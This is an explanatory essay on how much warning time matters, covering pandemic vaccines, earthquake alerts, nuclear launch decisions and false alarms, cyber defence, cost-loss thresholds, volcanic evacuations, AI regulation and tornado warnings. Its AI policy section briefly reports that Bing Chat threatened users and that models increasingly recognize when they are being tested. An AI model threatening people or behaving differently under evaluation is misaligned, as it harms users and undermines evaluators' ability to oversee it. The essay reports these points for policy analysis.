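Earlier detection lets a response start sooner. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries endorsed in 2021, aims to speed up implementation by having vaccines, tests and treatments ready for use within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020.

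Designing the vaccine took very little of that time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence in two days and gave a volunteer the first dose on day 65. Most of the remaining time went on testing vaccines in people. Researchers have to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers, wait for the doses to take effect, and then wait until enough people catch the disease to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups. Companies saved months by overlapping the trial phases, and manufactured millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

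The plan is to save the remaining time by doing more work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic, so that only the part specific to the new virus has to change. Factories and trial sites would stay ready, and regulators would agree in advance on the evidence they need. This resembles designing the container and fuse of a nuclear device before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid. The plan works best when the new virus belongs to a family researchers have already studied.

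Barnsley and colleagues, in a 2024 modeling study in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths worldwide. But a virus that doubles every 3.5 days would double 28 times in that period, enough for one infection to become hundreds of millions. In 2020, day 100 would have fallen on April 20, when hospital deaths in England had already passed their peak. Even with a fast vaccine, other measures are therefore still needed to slow the spread until it arrives.

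By the end of 2025 nobody had taken a vaccine against a previously unknown virus from genome to authorization in 100 days. The work had also lost funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had designed so quickly.

Responses have become much faster where a candidate vaccine already exists. Rwanda began vaccinating health workers against Marburg virus in 2024, nine days after declaring an outbreak. In 2025 Uganda started a trial of a vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola virus four days after declaring an outbreak. Health workers contained the Ugandan outbreak at 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

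## What responses work when warning lasts only seconds or minutes?

Officials have days to decide how to respond to even a fast-growing outbreak, but an earthquake alert gives them seconds and a missile attack gives them minutes. That is too little time for people to learn what is happening, consult each other and choose a response. They can respond in time only if they have settled beforehand which signal will trigger which response.

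People can carry out such a decision in several ways. In automatic action, a machine detects the signal and responds without human approval, as when a gas valve closes. In pre-delegated human action, someone on duty already has authority to respond but still judges whether the signal is real. In a rehearsed drill, people only have to recognize the signal and do something they have practiced, such as getting under a desk.

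### Outrunning the shaking

An earthquake's primary waves travel at about 6 kilometers per second and usually do little damage. Its secondary waves travel at about 3.5 kilometers per second and shake the ground much harder. Sensors near the rupture pick up the primary waves, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out over networks far faster than either wave.

Suppose the nearest sensors are 20 kilometers from where the rupture starts. Primary waves reach them after 3.3 seconds. The system takes another 5 seconds to collect readings and make its estimate. Phones receive the alert 3 seconds later, 11.3 seconds after the rupture begins.

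| Distance from the start of the rupture | Secondary waves arrive after | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 8.6 seconds | None |
| 60 km | 17.1 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 km | 28.6 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 200 km | 57.1 seconds | 46 seconds |

In this example, nobody within about 40 kilometers gets any warning. Each second saved in processing or delivery shrinks that radius by 3.5 kilometers. The people nearest the rupture usually feel the worst shaking, so warning tends to be shortest where people need it most. When a magnitude 6.4 earthquake hit northern California in December 2022, the people who felt the strongest shaking told reporters they had too little time to take cover, according to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test*. Very large earthquakes are a partial exception because they can rupture a fault for hundreds of kilometers, so a city far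 from the starting point may get both a long warning and violent shaking.

Ten seconds of warning is enough for many machines to reach a safer state. A train moving at 110 kilometers per hour that brakes at 1 meter per second squared slows to 74 kilometers per hour in ten seconds, losing more than half of its kinetic energy. Elevators can stop at the nearest floor and open their doors, valves can shut off gas, and factories can halt assembly lines. If the alert is false, trains are delayed and someone has to turn the gas back on.

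Earthquake warning systems sometimes issue false alerts. The Japan Meteorological Agency, which has run a nationwide public warning service since 2007, says lightning, accidents or a faulty device can trigger a false alert when the system relies on one seismograph. The system also has trouble separating earthquakes that strike almost simultaneously. The South China Morning Post reported that in January 2018 it misidentified two minor tremors in different places as one large earthquake, and millions of people braced for shaking that never came.

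The Japanese agency counts a forecast as accurate if it falls within one level of the measured shaking on the national intensity scale. The share of accurate forecasts fell to a low of 28 percent in the fiscal year that ended in March 2011, when the Tohoku earthquake set off many overlapping aftershocks and the system faced its busiest period until then. It recovered to 56 percent the following year.

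The US system, ShakeAlert, covers California, Oregon and Washington. *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert 2.0* describes a test on recordings of past earthquakes. Of the 25 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, the system missed 16 percent, and its false alert rate was 8 percent. For earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and up, it missed about 37 percent. In live operation from 2019 to 2023, it detected most earthquakes in its region, but it missed four of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the edge of the sensor network, and placed three others more than 100 kilometers from their true location (Lux, Smith and Böse, 2024, *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*). In December 2025 it sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened.

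An accurate alert can still arrive too late. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using "Did You Feel It?"* (2025) compared when ShakeAlert published its alerts with what the public reported. Many people had less warning than expected, or got the alert late or not at all, so delivery delays must be large and variable. Phone app alerts usually arrive in under five seconds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*.

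### Ten minutes for a president

A missile attack allows more time than an earthquake, but the response is much harder to choose. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the sequence in the United States. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Early-warning teams assess how likely it is that an attack is under way, and senior officers may bring in the president within minutes. Ground radars can confirm long-range missiles about 10 minutes after launch. The Pentagon's command center can transmit a presidential order in about a minute, and crews can launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving it.

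If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes, the president has to order the launch of land-based missiles by about minute 27 for them to leave before the warheads arrive. That is 17 minutes after radars confirm the attack, but officers also need time to assess the data, connect the president with advisers and explain the options. Analysts therefore estimate that the president has under ten minutes to decide, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, allows up to twelve.

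An officer who follows the US president everywhere carries a book of prepared nuclear strike options. Jimmy Carter found the original version too complicated for a quick choice, so planners reduced it to a short list. The president still decides whether to order a strike.

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The pressure to do it comes mainly from missiles in silos, which cannot move out of the way as bombers and submarines can. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, found that successive administrations had kept the option while planning not to depend on it.

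### Giving the authority away in advance

In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to get an order from the president to its forces, so Dwight Eisenhower gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain cases, a policy called pre-delegation. In April 1956 he let air defense forces use them against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 he had approved broader instructions that let certain top commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to reach the president.

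Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much authority to use nuclear weapons without his approval. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tightened the wording of the instructions so that no commander would assume that authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and the commanders' authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. Even so, the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons.

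In 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Another standing order called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of them was responsible. Lyndon Johnson changed it in 1968 after the advisers at a meeting unanimously recommended doing so. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal pre-delegation appears to have ended in 1992. Better warning and communications had made it less necessary, and Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told her that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits.

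In the 1980s, the Soviet Union went further towards automation by developing a system called Perimeter. If certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few people in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos (National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012)). Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on an early warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But it leaves the final step to a few people who would know very little about what had happened.

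### Three false alarms

The US missile warning system routinely produced false signals. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that command posts held from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 over routine sensor readings and changes to equipment, and another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a higher-level conference with senior officers, and none led to the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

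On November 9, 1979, software simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received calls reporting first 250 missiles and then 2,200, according to the memoir of his colleague Robert Gates. He was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that other systems had detected nothing. Ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

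Two other command posts received data directly from the sensors, and staff there noticed within a minute that the picture was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) reported to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

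A faulty computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the next alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, the chip began replacing some zeros with twos. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles from submarines, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

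Officers again doubted the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the incident lasted 33 minutes, according to the timeline reconstructed in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023). Twenty-four minutes in, when everyone was apparently convinced that the data were wrong, an officer called the higher-level conference. This set off further preparations, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off.

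Engineers then changed the software to catch the error if it came back. The error recurred on June 6, and the software did not immediately recognize it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the format of the test message and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, which its staff could not see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

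The third alarm came on September 26, 1983, at a time of high tension over new US missiles in Europe. Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when its computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar had detected nothing.

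The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Several levels of command stood between his bunker and any launch, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. His judgment was still valuable, because he could not have known that others would catch the error.

In each case, people checked the warning against a source that did not share its fault. Podvig finds the presence of people less reassuring than the senators did. He thinks the operators in 1980 gave too much weight to a display that their own sensor data contradicted, because their procedures were based on the assumption that an attack could come at any moment. No checklist covered strange machine behavior with no known cause.

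### Should the missiles come off alert?

Taking missiles off alert means making a physical change so that nobody can launch them quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is Hair-Trigger Alert?* argues that doing this to land-based missiles would immediately reduce the risk of an accidental launch or a launch on false warning, and would encourage Russia to do the same.

The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* argues that the missiles can be launched only after a presidential order, and that their readiness deters attack. Chambers and colleagues also oppose taking the missiles off alert. They cite a 2010 US government review, which warned that in a crisis an enemy would have a reason to attack before the United States finished putting its missiles back on alert. They add that an enemy would be less confident in a disarming strike if the silos might be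 empty when its warheads arrived.

The disagreement depends largely on how much a president would lose by waiting. Chambers and colleagues think pressure to fire the silo missiles quickly would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Submarines could retaliate hours or days later, so the decision to use them could wait until after the warheads land, provided the president or a successor could still get an order through.

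That makes reliable communications more valuable than a few extra minutes of warning, and Chambers and colleagues recommend giving them priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a related proposal, "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response. This would keep the missiles ready while removing much of the pressure to use them based on a warning, and it seems better than either extreme.

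### What to hand over to a machine

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Can people undo it? | Who decides at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get under a desk | A minute | Yes | Each person, after drills |
| Slow trains, close gas valves | Delays and repair visits | Yes | Machine |
| Start bomber engines | Fuel, and perhaps alarm abroad | Yes | Duty officer |
| Launch nuclear missiles | Possibly a nuclear war | No | President |

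Automation suits responses that do little harm and can be reversed, but it is dangerous when the response is itself a catastrophe. An earthquake system that is occasionally wrong is still worth having. In the nuclear case, the senators counted 147 possible threats in 18 months, or 98 a year. If a machine judged 99.9 percent of them correctly and launched missiles in response to the rest, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once a decade.

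A short warning time therefore does not by itself justify automation. Neither a train driver with ten seconds nor a president with ten minutes has enough time to investigate properly. The driver can safely act without investigating, but a president who does so may kill millions of people because of a false alarm.

A reversible response can still do harm. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect American aircraft preparing for war and start preparing too, and an unnamed official could not rule it out.

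Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that nuclear automation could make nuclear threats more effective by making them more credible. An enemy might doubt that a leader would carry out a threat, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would. Automation also makes a false alarm worse, because nobody can change their mind. In February 2026 a senior US defense official told *The Washington Post* that a human remains in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons.

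That policy leaves room for AI earlier in the chain. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. This might give a president more time, but it could also make false alarms harder to spot. In 1980, officers could see that the random numbers made no sense, but they might trust a plausible assessment from an AI system. Direct access to independent sensor data, the safeguard that worked in 1980, would matter even more.

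### Cyberattacks at machine speed

Some attacks on computer networks now move too fast for people to review each step. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminal intruders take to move from the first computer they compromise to others on the same network. It reported an average of 48 minutes for 2024 and 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. If a security team needs an hour to investigate an alert, its urgency ratio against the average intruder in 2025 is about 2.

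AI speeds up the rest of the attack too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, though it banned accounts as it found them. It advised defenders to use AI to detect threats and respond to incidents.

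Some automated defenses fit the rule for earthquakes. Microsoft's security software can disconnect a suspect computer or disable a user account without waiting for an analyst, who can reverse the step later. Automatically breaking into the attacker's computers in return would be much riskier, because the attack may be coming through machines owned by a hospital or another victim.

An action that does little harm on one computer can also do serious harm when software takes it on many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An automatic response that shuts off one laptop is easy to undo, but the same response across a whole hospital system could do as much harm as the attack. Defenders therefore need a limit on how many machines the software can disconnect before a person has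 to approve more.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before an attack, while programmers still have time to test the fixes. In a competition run by the US research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43.

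## When should anyone act while the warning is still ambiguous?

An earthquake system can close a gas valve on a doubtful signal because a false alarm costs so little. Weather forecasters have a formula for this kind of judgment, the cost-loss rule. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the hazard arrives, and the hazard would otherwise do damage L. If the hazard has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution pays when

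p > C / L

A farmer who can spend $2,000 to protect a $40,000 crop from frost should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5 percent. On nights with a 6 percent chance, protecting the crop is the right decision even though the farmer will waste the money 94 times in 100.

L counts only the damage that the precaution prevents, so a precaution that prevents half the damage is justified only at twice the probability. The formula also treats a $40,000 loss as exactly 20 times as bad as a $2,000 loss, but a farmer who would go bankrupt after a single frost should act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

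### What waiting is worth

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what waiting is worth when a decision cannot be undone. If a government floods a valley to build a dam, it cannot get the valley back after learning that the valley was worth more than the electricity, whereas if it waits, it can still build later. The gain from keeping the choice open, called option value, can justify delay even when the dam looks worthwhile on average.

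With a catastrophe, waiting may be the irreversible choice. Suppose a hazard would do $100 billion of damage, and a full response costing $10 billion would prevent all of it. The cost-loss threshold is then 10 percent. Scientists will know in a year whether the hazard is real. Spending $0.1 billion now on designs and measurements would let officials order the full response next year and still finish in time. Without that first step, a response ordered next year would be too late.

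| Choice today | Cost if the hazard is real | Cost if it is not | Average cost at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Order the full response | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Take the first step, then decide | $10.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |

At a 1 percent probability, the full response costs ten times what it is worth, but the first step saves $0.8 billion on average. The first step is worth taking at any probability above about 0.11 percent, which is its cost divided by the $90 billion it makes it possible to save.

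Suppose officials have taken the first step and the probability has risen to 20 percent. Under the cost-loss rule, the full response is worth its cost. But ordering it today costs $10 billion, while waiting a year and ordering it only if the hazard is real costs $2 billion on average, so the option value of waiting is $8 billion. If a year's delay would make the response too late, waiting costs $20 billion on average and officials should order the response today.

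Usually nobody is sure how much time is left. If q is the chance that a year's delay is too long, and the hazard's probability is 20 percent, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (10 + 90q) billion dollars. That is less than the cost of acting now as long as q is below 44 percent. If the hazard's probability is 50 percent, q has to be below 11 percent. This assumes that scientists will know within the year whether the hazard is real. If they will be just as unsure next year, waiting uses up time and has no option value.

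### Asteroid thresholds

Estimating p, C and L is hard during a crisis, so astronomers and space agencies agreed beforehand on what would trigger action. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) accepted three thresholds in Vienna on February 1, 2017, which are set out in its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
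|---|---|---|---|
| The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Preparations on the ground begin | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

The group described the 1 percent threshold for warnings as "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late". It added that chances above 1 percent are rare, and that the public and governments can understand the figure. None of these reasons comes from a cost-loss calculation, but the thresholds roughly fit one, because issuing a warning and planning a mission on paper both cost little.

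Preparations on the ground start only when the chance of impact reaches 10 percent. By then astronomers can usually work out the risk corridor, the strip of the Earth where the object might land, so emergency managers know which places have to prepare. The minimum object size for these preparations is set low, at 20 meters, because the Chelyabinsk object, which did surprising damage, was about 18 meters wide.

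A true cost-loss rule would lower the required probability as the asteroid gets bigger. Under SMPAG's thresholds, a 60-meter asteroid with a 1.1 percent chance of impact triggers mission planning, while a 1-kilometer asteroid with a 0.9 percent chance doesn't, although it could do far more damage. SMPAG wanted the thresholds to be simple. Astronomers would presumably not ignore the larger asteroid.

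If astronomers' probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at 1 percent will be false alarms. An agreed threshold makes these easier to accept, because nobody has to defend a personal decision to raise the alarm. Crossing the threshold also commits people only to the next step. After the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4, for example, SMPAG only reviewed the facts and kept watching, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*.

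### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 the CDC, the US public health agency, identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which caused about 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Blood tests showed that more than 200 recruits had caught it from each other, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. But investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns, and *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official at the time, describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths.

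*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account, and David Sencer, then the CDC's director, had recommended the program. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. They were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year. After that, they could not have restarted production for several months, so waiting would have ruled out producing a vaccine quickly.

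On March 10 an advisory committee recommended vaccinating the population. One member wanted to make the vaccine and store it instead. Three days later, a memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million.

Suppose the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic and the government valued each life at $200,000. The vaccine would have prevented a $10 billion loss, so spending $137 million on it would have been justified if the probability of a pandemic was above 1.4 percent. Many experts then thought a pandemic could come at any time, so the purchase was easy to defend.

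Injecting the vaccine was a separate decision that carried a risk of side effects. Officials feared that if they waited for the virus to spread, it would move faster than any campaign could vaccinate people. Their concern was reasonable, because the program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that pace it would have needed most of a year to reach all of the roughly 218 million Americans. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

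But by the time vaccinations began in the autumn, more than seven months had passed without a confirmed outbreak outside Fort Dix. A stockpile would have let officials wait for that information. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak "worthy of serious question and debate". They also think the program became harder to change or stop once it was a presidential initiative.

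Public trust suffered before the first injection because the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government took on liability for side effects, which suggested to many people that something was wrong with it. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. In early data, the rate was about seven times higher in vaccinated people than in unvaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the increase as one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 extra cases.

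Such a risk would have been small compared with a pandemic, but there was no pandemic. Officials halted the program on December 16, and in February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. That is a good argument for making the vaccine, but a weaker one for giving it to 45 million people before the virus had spread.

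### Two volcanoes

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began producing more earthquakes than usual in July 1975. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reports 3,189 volcanic earthquakes in the year before the first explosion, compared with a normal rate of about 15 a month. According to its timeline, the prefect, the senior French official on the island, was warned in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption.

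Explosions of steam and rock began at a volcano in Guadeloupe in July 1976. Scientists disagreed about whether magma, or molten rock, was rising, which would have made a far deadlier eruption possible. On August 15 the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and the evacuation lasted four to six months. The volcano produced more strong explosions, but no magma reached the surface and nobody died. The cost was about 60 percent of Guadeloupe's annual economic output, excluding uninsured belongings and livestock, according to Komorowski et al., in *Improving crisis decisionmaking at times of uncertain volcanic unrest Guadeloupe 1976*.

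Guadeloupe had about 325,000 people, so the cost was nearly three years of average output for each person evacuated. If a life is valued at a round 100 years of average output, the evacuation was worth its cost only if staying carried at least a 3 percent risk of death. If an eruption would have killed half the people in the zone, its probability had to be at least about 6 percent to justify the evacuation.

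In 1976 there was no agreed probability to compare with such a figure. Scientists published opposing papers, and many residents came to think the evacuation had been unnecessary or exaggerated, according to SwissEduc's *Guadeloupe and Martinique*. Hincks and colleagues propose treating a volcano's signs as a doctor treats symptoms, combining them into a single probability instead of arguing over each one. That probability would also have helped in deciding when to let people return, because an evacuation costs more every day while the danger may be falling. The crisis did bring more money for monitoring the volcano.

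Martinique, another French island nearby, had shown what could happen if officials waited. Mount Pelée began erupting on April 23, 1902. The eruption quickly grew stronger, died down for a few days, and intensified again in early May. Ash fell on the villages, and some people moved to the town of Saint-Pierre because they thought it was safer. There was no general evacuation. On May 8 a cloud of hot gas and ash destroyed the town. The eruption killed about 29,000 people, including Governor Louis Mouttet and his wife.

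Saint-Pierre had 15 days of warning, far more than residents needed to leave on foot or by boat. The lull made the danger look smaller shortly before the eruption. Scientists had barely studied this kind of eruption, so even a careful estimate of the risk from known types, such as lava and falling ash, would have been far too low. The cost-loss rule cannot correct for a hazard missing from the estimate.

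### The evidence dilemma in AI

Policymakers dealing with AI face a similar problem, because some of the harms they worry about have never happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may lock in useless or even harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of early action a little more mildly, saying that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary.

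One argument for waiting is that rules go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws take years to draft and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers questions, so these rules may miss some of the systems they were meant to cover. An outdated rule still costs money to obey, and governments may be slow to repeal it.

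Another argument for waiting is that nobody knows p. Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. This is a serious problem for the cost-loss rule, because if L is the end of civilization, even a tiny, invented probability can justify almost any cost.

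Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in 2024. They argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence, which leaves room for lighter measures on less evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting will not produce the evidence policymakers need, partly because AI companies hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and according to the paper, Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A good safety record can also mislead when the failure would be a new one. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. The paper also cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation.

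They add that five of the 17 authors who called for a high standard of evidence had business ties that their article did not disclose. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Testing could miss a dangerous ability before release, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested. Developers also have less incentive to look for such abilities because much of the harm would fall on others. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is not independent of Bengio and colleagues' safety report, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

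Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what AI developers can do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, much as a food regulator might require nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce evidence. Their proposals include registering the most capable models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

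Requiring AI developers to register and report is the small first step in the worked example, and it can be worthwhile even when the probability of catastrophe is far too low to justify a ban. Casper and colleagues call the risk of requiring some companies to do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That seems too quick, because small developers may find the paperwork harder than large ones do, and a registration threshold based on computing power can go out of date. Still, an outdated reporting rule does much less harm than an outdated ban. Several governments, including China, the European Union and the United States, have begun to adopt some of these measures, though Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to know how useful they are.

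Better evidence does not settle when to act. The first edition described two kinds of safeguard that might help. One triggers specific measures when new evidence of risk appears, as the asteroid thresholds do, and AI companies have written capability thresholds of this kind for themselves. The other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The choice matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because only the second approach then delays a release. In 2025 several developers leaned towards the second, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

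The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor, who disagree about how much evidence regulation needs.

Option value supports part of the case for regulating AI early and part of the case for waiting. Adopting a rule that governments cannot easily repeal is like flooding a valley, so there is something to gain by learning more first. The same is true of releasing an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, because the developer can never recall it. But waiting is less useful for AI than for asteroids, because telescopes will go on measuring an asteroid's path whatever governments decide, while much of the evidence about AI will appear only if someone requires developers to produce it.

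## Does more warning always lead to a better response?

A warning helps only if people use the time it gives them. Tornadoes are a good test case because the United States has decades of records of tornado warnings with different lead times.

### Beyond 15 minutes

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used regression to separate the effect of warning lead time from other factors in US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Warnings cut injuries by over 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but longer warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning. This result depended on five very deadly tornadoes, so Simmons and Sutter did not consider it robust.

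Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports that only 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes in the study killed anyone. Simmons told the site that the largest tornadoes almost always get the longest warnings because they stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect. They are also the deadliest, which can make long warnings look harmful. Simmons added that someone hit by the strongest kind of tornado without a reinforced room is probably no better off with an hour's warning than with two minutes'.

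More recent data show the same problem. Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, found that 2.2 percent of warned tornadoes between October 2007 and 2023 killed someone, compared with 0.8 percent of unwarned ones. About 93 percent of the deadly warned tornadoes were strong, compared with about 16 percent of all tornadoes, so the higher rate does not mean that warnings made tornadoes deadlier.

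Chatwin and colleagues then grouped the warned tornadoes by lead time and found no significant link between lead time and the chance of a death. But only 298 of these tornadoes were deadly, about 37 in each of the eight groups, so chance alone could move a group's figure by roughly 30 percent either way. Because the groups were so small and the comparison did not adjust for tornado strength, it cannot rule out a benefit from longer warnings.

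Cho and Kurdzo, in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, did adjust for tornado strength, population and housing. Using data from 1998 to 2017, they estimated that a warning cuts deaths and injuries by 55 percent. They too found no statistically meaningful effect of lead time.

A likely explanation is that sheltering does not take long. For *A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast*, Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues asked 136 visitors to the National Weather Center in Oklahoma how long they would need to reach shelter. The average answer was 8.75 minutes. With 15 minutes' warning, the urgency ratio for sheltering is already below 0.6, and another 15 minutes adds little.

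Other responses take longer, such as moving people out of mobile homes or calling in hospital staff. NSSL reports that forecasters alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado in March 2025, and that this may have saved dozens of lives. But a similar system gave over an hour's notice of a tornado that killed five people in Greenfield, according to NOAA. Neither case shows what would have happened with less notice.

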